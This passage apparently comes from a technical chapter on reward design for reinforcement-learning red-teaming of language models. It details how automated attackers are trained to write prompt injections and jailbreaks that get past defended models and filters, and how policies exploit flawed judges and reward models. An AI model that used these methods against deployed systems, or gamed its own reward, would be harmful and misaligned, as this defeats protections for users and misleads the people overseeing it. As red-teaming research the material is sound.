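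When only the response is visible, the judge can be a classifier, such as the offensive-language detector that Perez and colleagues used. A classifier can't distinguish between attacks that get identical responses. If the target refuses a hundred attacks in the same words, they all get the same score, including the one that came closest to working.

A language model can grade a response against written criteria and give partial credit. Liu, Kemik and colleagues at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia have a judge rate how well each response complies with the bank's policy, from 0 to 1. The attacker's reward is one minus this rating, and a rating below 0.25 counts as a successful attack. Suppose a group of 12 attacks produces eleven clear refusals, rated 1, and one partly helpful response, rated 0.6. A yes-or-no reward would be zero for all 12, and the attacker would learn nothing. With the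 graded reward, the attack that produced the partly helpful response gets a reward of 0.4 and an advantage of about 1.7.

They use the same idea when a filter screens requests before they reach the chatbot. A blocked request gets no reward, but one that passes the filter can get a small reward even if the chatbot then refuses. The policy can therefore learn to get past the filter first.

A program scores outputs consistently but checks only what its author specified. When Du and colleagues tried their attacks on GPT-4o-mini, a keyword check counted 39.4% of single attempts as successes, while GPT-4o as the judge counted 13.5%. With GPT-4o as the target, the figures were 41.4% and 25.0%.

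The least informative output is a bare yes or no, such as whether a filter blocks a message. How much information it provides depends on how often each result occurs. Each result provides one bit if half the attempts succeed, but only 0.08 bits on average if one in a hundred does, because the searcher could then guess nearly every result in advance.

### Agreeing is not the same as acting

*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) shows why replacing a poor reward with a richer one that measures something similar can fail. Its system, AutoInject, writes prompt injections against AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email. The attacker plants text in something the agent reads to make the agent take one exact action, such as sending a message to a particular address.

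Earlier automated attacks on chatbots often maximised the probability that the reply would open with words of agreement. This reward is smooth, but an agent can agree and then use the wrong tool or address, or take the right action without any words of agreement. GCG, an attack of this kind that uses the target's gradients, succeeded in 23.0% of cases on Qwen3-4B and 20.2% on Gemma 3 4B. AutoInject reached 42.5% and 35.0% without access to the target's gradients. The reward explains only part of this gap, since a random search guided by the same kind of feedback as AutoInject reached 30.0% and 26.3%.

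AutoInject gets its main reward from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks in which a program checks whether the agent carried out the planted instruction. The check is exact but says nothing about near misses. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr therefore added a comparison. A second language model, usually GPT-4o-mini, reads the new text and the best one so far and judges which is more likely to work. Its probability for the new text, $r_{\text{pref}}$, becomes part of the reward:

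$$R = 0.7\, r_{\text{sec}} + 0.3\, r_{\text{util}} + \gamma\, r_{\text{pref}}$$

Here $r_{\text{sec}}$ is 1 if the planted instruction worked, and $r_{\text{util}}$ is 1 if the agent also completed its user's task. The comparison needs no extra queries to the target, but it is only a guess about what might work, so its weight $\gamma$ falls in steps from 0.8 to 0.1 as the search uses up its 260 queries per task.

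At the start, the comparison score can outweigh whether the text actually succeeded. Leaving the user's task aside, a failed text with a comparison score of 0.95 gets a reward of 0.76, while a successful one with a score of 0.05 gets 0.74. This matters little if the comparison model is roughly right or no text has succeeded yet, and the score's weight drops after the first 26 queries.

The comparison helped most where successes were rare. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, removing it lowered the success rate from 36.6% to 25.0% on GPT-5-nano, but only from 97.7% to 95.1% on GPT-4.1-nano, which was easier to attack. Across all the tasks, AutoInject's success rate was 58.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, compared with 23.6% for the best of six handwritten attacks. With GPT-5-nano, the rates were 11.5% and 1.6%.

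### Random responses and repeated queries

Most chatbots' replies are partly random, so a text succeeds only with some probability $q$, and a single yes-or-no reward has variance $q(1-q)$. Averaging $k$ tries divides the variance by $k$ but multiplies the number of queries by $k$.

With a fixed number of queries $B$, the searcher has to choose between testing more texts and testing each one more often. Write $V_{\text{text}}$ for the variance of success rates between texts and $V_{\text{target}}$ for the average variance that comes from the target's randomness. Testing each text $k$ times leaves $B/k$ texts, and the variance of the average reward is

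$$\frac{k}{B}\left(V_{\text{text}} + \frac{V_{\text{target}}}{k}\right) = \frac{k\,V_{\text{text}} + V_{\text{target}}}{B}$$

For a fixed number of queries, the variance of the average reward is smallest when each text is queried once ($k = 1$). If the variance between texts, $V_{\text{text}}$, is 0.02 and the variance between repeated queries of the same text, $V_{\text{target}}$, is 0.10, querying four times per text increases the variance of the average by half. The variance of the policy-gradient estimate has the same form, so a plain policy gradient usually learns more from new texts than from repeated queries. Repetition makes sense when writing a text and training on it costs more than querying the target. Hao and colleagues, for instance, averaged three images per prompt.

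Repeated testing is more important when someone picks the best-scoring text from many. Of 1,000 texts that each work 5% of the time, about 50 will succeed on the first try and look much better than the rest. On a second try, only two or three of those 50 will succeed.

The same effect can distort published results. When AutoInject attacked a GPT-5-nano agent, the agent completed 90.2% of its users' tasks, compared with 80.4% without an attack. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr attribute this rise to the part of the reward given for completing the user's task. But their measure counts a success if any one of many tries both succeeds as an attack and completes the task, so repeated tries probably contributed too.

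Another approach is to make the reward less sensitive to harmless variation. In *GRL-Prompt*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to choose worked examples for a prompt, and found that varying responses from black-box models made training harder. They scored each response on its similarity to a reference answer, combining a measure based on the text itself with one based on embeddings, which represent the text's meaning as numbers. This way, a correct answer in different words loses less reward. A weighting of 40% text and 60% embeddings worked best in most cases.

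Averaging helps less with a judge's mistakes. It cancels random errors, but a judge that misunderstands the criteria will make the same mistake every time. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, had language-model judges vote 5 or 16 times on which of two stories was better. Accuracy improved only modestly, and the researchers went back to one vote for each order of presentation to save computation.

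### False wins in a bank's red-teaming loop

A policy gradient contains no information about what the searcher meant. It raises the probability of whatever earns a high score, including texts that score well because of a broken server, a loophole in the task or a confused judge. Liu, Kemik and colleagues studied these false wins in a system that tests the guardrails of a financial-services chatbot. One round of their loop goes like this:

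1. A goal generator picks four goals and writes a success criterion for each. The attacker, a 20-billion-parameter model that others had modified to refuse less, writes 12 attacks per goal.
2. A program sends the 48 attacks to the guarded system, and a scorer rates the responses.
3. The program removes invalid attempts, near-duplicates and any group whose rewards hardly differ.
4. The trainer makes one update to a small adapter on the attacker.
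5. The program merges the adapter into the attacker and starts the next round.

A run has 50 rounds, or 2,400 attacks. The goals start out detailed and can become vaguer as the attacker succeeds more often.

The scorer depends on the goal. A language model judges whether a response broke a policy, while a simple program checks whether the target revealed its secret instructions. Separating the scorer from the trainer lets the bank modify one without changing the other.

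The simplest false successes come from technical faults. If the target returns nothing or the judge's verdict is unreadable, the program records the target as fully compliant, so that a crash can't earn a reward. It then leaves the attempt out of the update, because counting it as a failure would teach the policy to avoid a text for reasons unrelated to the text.

A second kind of misleading reward comes from a loophole in the task. In one task, the attacker has to include a given piece of personal information, such as a phone number, without a detector noticing it. The easiest way to fool the detector is to leave the number out or change a digit, so the bank's reward gives credit only if the exact value is present. OpenAI's GPT-Red also checks whether attacks are valid.

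A literal search for the value wrongly rejects attacks that disguise the number but keep it recoverable. Liu, Kemik and colleagues compared three more flexible checkers on 800 cases from the attacker. Jev, a commercial model that returns decisions instead of text, did best: it missed 3.0% of the values that were present and wrongly reported 2.5% of those that were absent. Claude Opus 4.8 did almost as well, at 3.5% and 3.0%. A third checker, which turned the text into an image and read it back, missed 19.0% and wrongly reported 5.0%.

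Even a small error rate in the checker can matter when most attempts are invalid. Suppose that 90 of 100 attacks leave the value out, and the detector misses the value in two of the other ten. A checker with Jev's error rates would wrongly accept about 2.3 of the 90 invalid attacks, and the detector would flag none of them because they contain no value to detect. The checker would also accept about 1.9 of the two real successes, so more than half of the rewarded attacks would be false wins.

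The third kind comes from the judge, which may reward a response that breaks some rule without achieving the attacker's assigned goal. In the paper's invented example, the goal is a chocolate-cake recipe, but the chatbot leaks someone's email address and phone number. If the judge counts the leak as a success, it reinforces an attack that didn't produce the recipe. One such mistake can have a large effect, because a lone success accounts for half the weight of its group's update.

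Liu, Kemik and colleagues searched old verdicts by Opus 4.8 and found 274 attacks that it had judged successful but where its own explanation suggested such a mismatch. One of the researchers then read the goal, criterion and response in each case and concluded that all 274 attacks had missed their goal. Jev rejected 223 of them, or 81.4%.

Part of this result reflects Jev's general strictness. In a larger set of recorded responses, it rejected 33.5% of the successes that Opus had credited. Its much higher rejection rate on the 274 cases suggests that it does detect mismatches. However, nobody checked how many of the other rejected successes were real, and a judge that rejects real successes removes rewards that are already scarce.

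The study also shows why agreement with an existing judge is a weak test of a new one. Training a small model called Laya on Opus's verdicts raised its agreement with Opus from 52.7% to 92.3%, but such training also passes on any systematic errors in those verdicts.

The 274 cases came from a search for suspicious explanations, so they can't be used to estimate how common false wins are. A single reviewer, who was also an author, decided which ones were false. The comparison used recorded responses, so it is unknown whether a better judge would have produced a better attacker. The errors also don't prove that the attacker had learned to exploit the judge, since a judge can make mistakes even when no attacker is trained against it.

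### How far a score can rise before it misleads

A policy that trains against an imperfect judge looks for texts with high scores, and some texts score highly because the judge is wrong about them. As the policy searches harder, these texts can make up a larger share of what it finds. The score then keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure levels off or falls, which researchers call *over-optimisation*.

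Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a substitute for human opinion. A large "gold" reward model defined true quality, and smaller "proxy" models learned from its judgements. Policies trained on a proxy's scores, while the gold model measured how good their answers really were. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

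$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy's size and training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The gain is gone when $d$ is $e$ times as large, which is a KL divergence about 7.4 times that at the peak. Larger proxies gave better results. A KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given distance, but not a measurably higher gold score.

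In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that the same formula fits methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model.

Newer work connects the safe amount of searching to the amount of data behind the judge. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simplified model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The judge learns from $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any one question. If the policy may move a KL distance of at most $K$, its average gain in true quality can't exceed

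$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The first term limits how selective the policy can be, and the second limits how much anyone can know about which answers are good. Raising $K$ beyond roughly $\log(pM)$ does not improve the guarantee of quality and risks exploiting the judge's errors. Picking the best of $N$ samples gives a KL distance of about $\log N - 1$ when $N$ is large, so in this model the number of candidates worth choosing between grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

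The gain grows very slowly with data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The square root of $\log M$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score when the labels were clean, and about 95% when random noise had reversed a third of them. For the smallest proxy, however, plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well. Because the researchers chose or reweighted samples from a fixed model instead of training a policy, the exact limit may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

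Raychev and colleagues trained policies using language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges of short stories. A 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on readers' votes, served as the gold standard. Some of the smaller judges reasoned before deciding, and others gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on existing stories, but in seven of eight matched settings, training with the verdict-only judges produced policies with a higher peak rating.

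More training could also make a judge a worse source of reward. A reasoning judge trained for 250 steps was 79.2% accurate, yet it produced a better policy than the same judge trained for 300 steps, which was 82.3% accurate. Accuracy on existing texts doesn't show how a judge will score the unusual texts that a policy learns to write.

In another of their runs, a policy trained with a reasoning judge rose to a gold Elo rating of 803 and then fell to 501. (Elo ratings are computed from pairwise comparisons, as in chess.) Larger policies tended to decline earlier. Under the same judge, an eight-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and a four-billion-parameter one at about step 320. By contrast, Gao and colleagues had found that policy size made little difference to over-optimisation, though *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that they tested only two sizes.

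A high gold rating didn't guarantee good or varied writing either. One highly rated policy began 94% of its stories with the same line. When a different language model compared the two kinds of policy, it preferred those trained with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. The gold judge also gave only verdicts, so it may have rewarded the same features as the judges that seemed to do best.

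Given these results, a search should also use a second judge whose scores don't affect the reward. If the second judge's scores begin to fall while the reward is still rising, the policy is probably exploiting the first judge.

### Looking for overrated answers on purpose

Developers can also use this pressure to find a judge's errors before training a chatbot against it, but simply training a policy for too long against a reward model is an inefficient way to do so. Bukharin and colleagues trained for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, and human reviewers confirmed only about a fifth of the resulting answers as overrated. Many of the others were good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting.

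Their method, Adv-RM, instead rewards disagreement between two reward models. Write $R_1$ for the score from the model under test, $R_2$ for the score from a second model and $T$ for the average score that $R_1$ gives to ordinary answers to the same question. The attacker's reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

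where $C$ is a constant that makes the second case always worse. The threshold matters because the attacker could otherwise write plainly bad answers that both models rate poorly. The weight $\lambda$, which they set between 8 and 12, stops it from finding good answers that the two models merely like to different degrees. An answer with scores of 5 and 3 is probably good, and one with scores of 1 and −0.5 is more suspicious. With equal weights, the first earns 2 and the second 1.5. With $\lambda = 10$, the first earns −25 and the second 6.

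In a test with a gold reward model, the full method succeeded on 92.9% of training questions. Success required an above-average score from the model under test and a gold score almost two standard deviations below average. A version with equal weights succeeded on 16.4%.

They then attacked three of the leading reward models of the time, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human reviewers agreed that the attacker's answer was the worse of the pair in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, respectively. One model rewarded answers that repeated the question, another did not penalize gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third gave high scores to answers without punctuation.

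Automatic judges were less reliable here. For the 70-billion-parameter model, Llama 405B rated the attacker's answer the worse of the two in only 24% of cases, while human reviewers did so in 83%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the adversarial answers may fool the language-model judges as well.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less. Adv-RM retrains the reward model without new human labels by pairing each overrated answer with an ordinary answer of above-average quality and marking the ordinary one as better.

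The retrained models resisted over-optimisation for longer, but the best chatbot they produced was only slightly better than before. Their score on a standard benchmark rose only from 83.3 to 84.0, so the benchmark barely reflected the gain in robustness. Two rounds of retraining tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial examples made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar. The method also can't find answers that both reward models overrate, because it identifies bad answers only by the second model's low score.

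## When almost every attempt fails

Against a well-defended target, nearly all texts fail and get the same low reward, so the policy has almost nothing to learn from. This is called the *sparse reward* problem.

### How long the first success takes

If each text succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^n$.

| Success rate | Chance of a success in a group of 12 | In a group of 64 | Queries for a 95% chance |
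|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 72% | 99.9% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 11% | 47% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2% | 6.2% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.12% | 0.64% | 29,956 |

If one text in 1,000 succeeds, a group of 12 nearly always contains only failures. All the advantages are then zero, so the reward gives no gradient and the 12 queries are wasted. Larger groups don't produce more successes per query. The expected number of successes from 768 queries is 0.77, whether they are split into 64 groups of 12 or 12 groups of 64.

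Some training methods for mathematics throw away groups whose attempts all get the same reward and sample new ones until the batch is full. Yin and colleagues point out that this relies on having enough problems of medium difficulty. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, a program would need about 84 groups of 12, or about 1,000 queries, to get one group it could keep.

A long run of failures is also little help in estimating how many more attempts a success will take. After 3,000 failures in a row, the success rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, but it could be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a trillion.

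Still, a success rate of 1 in 1,000 doesn't make training hopeless. In their main experiment, Yin and colleagues sent 15,000 attacks to the target during training, which would include about 15 successes at that rate. The policy would have to learn a lot from those few examples, scattered over the whole run.

### Why even the exact gradient is small

Bad luck in sampling is only part of the problem, because the exact gradient is small too, as it was for one good token in a large vocabulary. When success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the policy gradient can be written as

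$$\nabla_\theta J = p\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z) \,\big|\, z \text{ succeeds}\big]$$

If one text in 1,000 succeeds, the gradient is a thousandth of the average push from a successful text.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a more general result. For rewards between −1 and 1,

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta J \rVert \le 6\,T\,G\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

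where $T$ is the length of the text, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards under the current policy, and $G$ is the most that the policy's logits can respond to a small change in its parameters. If the rewards for some input barely vary, the expected gradient for that input is close to zero. The average reward doesn't appear in the formula, so a policy whose texts are all equally mediocre is as stuck as one whose texts all fail.

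This fits the earlier observation that the gradient is the covariance between the reward and $\nabla \log \pi$, since a reward that hardly varies can't covary much with anything. The gradient can be much smaller than the bound. When successes are yes-or-no and rare, $\sigma$ is about $\sqrt{p}$, so the bound shrinks in proportion to $p^{1/3}$, but by the formula above, the gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to $p$.

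Razin and colleagues proved that PPO has the same problem. Optimisers that rescale each update don't solve it, because they rescale the whole batch together, so inputs whose rewards vary little still contribute almost nothing compared with the others.

One set of experiments separated the effect of small gradients from that of unlucky sampling by using classification tasks with so few possible answers that the exact gradient could be computed. Each network first learned to spread its probability over several labels per example. It was then rewarded for a single label, which for some examples was one it had learned to avoid. On those examples, reinforcement learning couldn't reach a high reward in a reasonable time, even with the exact gradient, but ordinary training on the correct labels reached one quickly.

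In a simplified linear model, reinforcement learning provably needs time of at least order $1/\sigma^2$ to make the correct answer the most probable one, where $\sigma$ is the initial standard deviation of the reward. Ordinary training needs at most order $\log(1/\sigma)$. If the initial success rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, the first bound grows a thousandfold and the second only doubles.

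They also tested the usual remedies on the seven text tasks that Ramamurthy and colleagues had used. In three of these, many inputs had low rewards that hardly varied. One was NarrativeQA, in which the model is supposed to answer questions about a passage, but the untrained model often continued the passage instead.

| Training on NarrativeQA | Reward on training questions | Reward on test questions |
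|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, default settings | 0.101 | 0.116 |
| Higher learning rate, best of three | 0.053 | 0.048 |
| Higher temperature, best of three | 0.077 | 0.118 |
| Entropy bonus, best of three | 0.080 | 0.113 |
| Training on examples first | 0.537 | 0.544 |

Raising the temperature or rewarding entropy makes every unlikely text more likely, and nearly all unlikely texts are bad. Training on examples raises the probability of good texts in particular.

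### Entropy collapse

A policy that does find a few successes can still get stuck by copying them too closely. Researchers track this with *entropy*, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

averaged over the positions in its texts. With natural logarithms, $H$ is zero when the next token is certain, about 0.5 for an 80–20 choice between two tokens, and 10.8 when all of GPT-2's tokens are equally likely.

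Suppose that a policy almost always writes in one style, which works 1% of the time, and that one text in 1,000 is in a second style, which works 60% of the time. In 1,500 attempts, the policy should get about 15 successes from the first style and one from the second. The updates mostly reinforce the exact wording of those 15. If this reduces the second style's share to one text in 10,000, the chance that it appears at all in the next 1,500 attempts falls from 78% to 14%. As the texts become more alike, so do their rewards, and the policy loses the gradient that might have moved it toward a different style.

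Yin and colleagues trained an attacker with plain GRPO against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. The attacker's policy entropy collapsed while its average reward stayed near zero.

When the policy trains on many goals at once, the easy ones can also crowd out the hard ones. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, studied this in mathematics. One update on a text $z$ for problem $x$ changes the log-probability of another text $z'$ for problem $x'$ by approximately

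$$\text{step size} \times A(x, z) \times \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z' \mid x')$$

where $A$ is the advantage. The dot product measures how far the two texts depend on the same parameters, so learning to solve one problem can make correct solutions to another less likely. Problems that the model already solves often produce most of the successes and therefore most of the useful updates. In one experiment, accuracy at the first attempt kept rising, but after about 300 steps the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell below that of the untrained model. Neither clipping nor the KL penalty prevented this.

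The same could happen in red teaming, where an attacker trained on a mixture of goals might get better on average while losing the few ways it had of achieving the hardest ones. Nguyen and colleagues addressed this by training only on problems with a low success rate, which helps only if that rate is above zero.

### PISmith: protecting variety and boosting rare successes

Yin and colleagues changed GRPO in two ways to make PISmith. They replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which applies only when entropy is below a cap:

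$$\text{bonus} = \begin{cases} \beta_H(\bar r)\, H(\pi_\theta) & \text{if } H(\pi_\theta) < H_{\text{cap}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Its strength depends on $\bar r$, the average reward at the current step:

$$\beta_H(\bar r) = \beta_{\text{base}} + (\beta_{\max} - \beta_{\text{base}})\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\tau - \bar r}{\tau}\right)$$

They set the cap and the threshold $\tau$ to 0.5, $\beta_{\text{base}}$ to 0.001 and $\beta_{\max}$ to 0.01. If 1% of attacks succeed, the strength is 0.0098, and it falls steadily to 0.001 as the success rate rises to 50%.

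The bonus needs a cap because the reward gives almost no gradient early in training, so an unlimited bonus would dominate the update and push the policy towards random tokens.

The KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus, since

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -H(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z)]$$

where $H(\pi)$ here is the entropy of whole texts. But the last term also penalises texts that the reference model finds unlikely. Yin and colleagues argue that this holds the attacker back, because the reference is a general-purpose model that doesn't know which attacks work.

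Their other change multiplies the advantage of each successful text by

$$w(\bar r) = 1 + (w_{\max} - 1)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\tau - \bar r}{\tau}\right)$$

with $w_{\max} = 5$ and $\bar r$ now the success rate within the group. Failed texts keep their normal advantage. In a group of 15 with one success, $w$ is 4.5 and the successful text's advantage rises from 3.7 to 16.7.

Under GRPO, a lone success already has as much weight as all the failures in its group combined, so Yin and colleagues aren't quite right that failures would dominate the gradient without reweighting successes. With yes-or-no rewards, reweighting leaves the expected direction of a group's update unchanged. In the example, it is equivalent to taking a step 4.2 times as large and lowering the baseline from 0.067 to 0.016. The policy therefore learns faster from goals where successes are rare, but a group without any success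 still contributes nothing.

The ablation fits this reading. Yin and colleagues trained attackers on 100 examples from one question-answering benchmark, then tested them against Meta-SecAlign-8B on that benchmark and 12 others. The table shows the average success rate of a single attempt.

| | Normal weight on successes | Extra weight on rare successes |
|---|---|---|
| No entropy bonus | 0.05 | 0.09 |
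| Entropy bonus | 0.57 | 0.87 |

The extra weight added 30 points when combined with the entropy bonus but did little without it. Plain GRPO scored 0.05, but it also kept the KL penalty. Dropping that penalty probably explains little of the improvement, because the version that scored 0.09 also lacked it, according to PISmith's formula.

Razin and colleagues had found that an entropy bonus didn't help, but their bonus had a fixed strength and no cap, and their starting model rarely did the task at all. Yin and colleagues started with a model that follows instructions, and gave it instructions that suggested a general approach to the attack. They gave plain GRPO the same instructions, so the comparison is fair, but the attacker probably succeeded occasionally from the start. An entropy bonus can stop a policy from abandoning what it can already write, but it doesn't direct the search toward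 successes the policy hasn't yet found.

More varied training data also helped. Training on 300 examples from three benchmarks instead of 100 from one raised the average from 0.87 to 0.99. In AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, adding a second set of tasks raised the single-attempt success rate against GPT-5-nano from 0.24 to 0.52. The lower figures were therefore partly due to narrow training rather than the strength of the defence.

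### Partial credit

If an attack has to pass several stages, the searcher can reward it for each stage it passes. Liu, Kemik and colleagues do this at the bank by rewarding attacks that get past an input filter.

Suppose that one attack in 20 passes the filter and one in 50 of those succeeds, so that one attack in 1,000 fully succeeds. Only 1.2% of groups of 12 attacks contain a full success, but 46% contain at least one attack that passes the filter. With partial credit for passing the filter, the policy can learn from those groups. If it learns to pass the filter 80% of the time, and one in 50 of the attacks that pass still succeeds, the overall success rate rises to 1.6% and 18% of groups contain a full success.

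Partial credit helps only if texts that do well at the early stage are also reasonably likely to succeed later. This may not be true, because the easiest way to pass a filter is to write something harmless, which then fails later.

In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) required their attacker to put its text between two markers, because otherwise it sometimes wrote extremely long and repetitive attacks. When they gave partial credit for the format alone, even a small amount, the policy quickly learned the format and neglected the attack. They got better results by rewarding only attacks that both worked and had the right format.

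GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain why a small credit for format did so much harm. Suppose the right format is worth 0.05, no attack in a group succeeds, and half the texts have the right format. The standard deviation is then 0.025, and the advantages are +1 and −1, as they would be if the format were worth 1. The 0.1 that the bank adds to the standard deviation would reduce them to ±0.2.

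When no natural stages exist, a judge can estimate which failures came closer to working, as the comparison model in AutoInject does. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr report a 21.88% success rate for AutoInject against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, while template attacks failed completely. This assumes the judge can recognise progress that hasn't yet changed the outcome.

### Starting from examples

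Training on examples before reinforcement learning was the only remedy that worked in Razin and colleagues' tests. The examples don't have to teach the whole task. When the first stage used only 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual training steps, reinforcement learning still reached 96% of the reward it achieved after the full first stage.

This assumes that someone has examples of success, which a red-teamer facing a new defence may not. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, found a way to make related examples without any successful attacks:

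1. They took ordinary prompts from a dataset and collected the target's response to each.
2. They swapped each pair, so that the response became the input and the prompt became the answer.
3. They trained an "investigator" model on the swapped pairs to predict which prompt had led to a given response.

Finding a prompt that produces a given response is hard, but running a model on any prompt gives a prompt and a response that together form a solved example of this problem. After training on such examples, the investigator wrote prompts on the right topic, but they didn't reliably produce the desired response. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues then trained it with DPO, a method that uses pairs of better and worse texts. The better prompt in each pair was the one that made the target more likely to write the desired response.

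The examples came from ordinary conversations, so this works best if unwanted responses depend on the prompt much as ordinary ones do. The second stage also avoids sparse rewards by using the target's token probabilities, which a strict black box doesn't reveal.

### Training on an easy target and a hard one together

A second, weaker target can also provide early successes. RL-Hammer, a method from Wen and colleagues, trains a small Llama model to write prompt injections. With plain GRPO, the attacks succeeded about 60% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B, which had no special defence, but almost never against defended and commercial models.

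Training on the easy target first and then switching didn't work. The attacker became too specialised in what fooled the easy target and still earned almost no reward on the hard one. In the middle of this training, however, it sometimes hit on strategies that worked on both. Wen and colleagues therefore sent every attack to both targets from the start, and used this reward:

| Result of the attack | Reward |
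|---|---|
| Works on both targets | 1 |
| Works only on the hard target | $\alpha$ |
| Works only on the easy target | $1 - \alpha$ |
| Works on neither | 0 |

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the reward is the share of targets on which the attack works. Suppose three attacks in a group of eight work only on the easy target. They get 0.5 each and the rest get zero, so the policy has something to learn from. Once all eight work on the easy target, they all get the same 0.5 for it, which the baseline cancels. The first attack that also works on the hard target then gets an advantage of 2.6. Rewarding only attacks that worked on both targets made learning much slower and the final attacks much weaker.

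Wen and colleagues also removed the KL penalty, because even a coefficient of 0.01 clearly lowered the final reward. The next table shows success rates on 100 test cases from InjecAgent, a set of simulated tasks in which an assistant uses tools.

| Targets during training | Llama 3.1 8B | Meta-SecAlign-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B only | 100% | 43% | 0% |
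| Llama 3.1 8B and Meta-SecAlign-8B | 98% | 98% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o | 98% | 14% | 98% |

The attacker trained only on Llama never succeeded against GPT-4o, while the one trained on both Llama and GPT-4o succeeded in 98% of cases. The method assumes that some attacks work on both targets and that the policy finds them before it specialises in the easy one. The difference in difficulty between the targets also matters. An attacker trained on Llama and GPT-5-mini succeeded in 92% of cases against GPT-5-mini but in none against GPT-5. Wen and colleagues then trained on GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 together, again with Llama as the easy target, and the attacker succeeded against GPT-5 in 72% of cases.

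The second target doubles the number of queries, but the extra ones go to an open model that the searcher can run privately. A full run still sends the hard target about 99,000 attacks, with 310 goals, eight attacks per goal and 40 passes. Wen and colleagues warn that a provider might notice and ban the account.

When Yin and colleagues trained RL-Hammer on their own 100 examples, it averaged 0.48 on the 13 benchmarks, compared with PISmith's 0.87. They suggest the two targets may have pulled the policy in different directions. On InjecAgent, the methods were almost equal against Meta-SecAlign-8B, at 0.98 and 0.99. Training budgets also affect such comparisons. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that both attackers did better against nearly every defence with their full published budgets than with the smaller one used in its main comparison.

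Researchers still use the pairing to test new defences. *Heads of Security* (2026), for example, pairs GPT-5.6-Luna with an undefended GPT-OSS-20B. A target that learns alongside the attacker can also gradually increase the difficulty. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes training the attacker beforehand so that the defender doesn't dominate.

### The propensity bound

All these remedies depend on the target doing something worth rewarding. The *propensity bound*, or PRBO, instead measures how close the target is to showing a behaviour it almost never shows. Chowdhury (2025) introduced it as a "variational lower bound" on the probability of a behaviour. Transluce, Chowdhury's non-profit research lab, explains in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* that the bound covers both how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a written criterion.

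A bound of this kind takes only a few lines to derive. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a response and $c(y)$ for the judge's score, from 0 to 1, of how far the response shows the behaviour. The quantity of interest is the target's average score:

$$P(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x)\, c(y)$$

If the behaviour is rare, almost every response sampled from the target scores zero. So take a second model $q$ that shows the behaviour readily, such as the same model with an added instruction to do so. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ turns the sum into an average over that model's responses:

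$$\log P(x) = \log\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x)\, c(y)}{q(y \mid x)}\right]$$

(If $q$ never writes some of the relevant responses, the left side is larger still.) The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality, and so

$$\log P(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\log \pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x) + \log c(y)\big]$$

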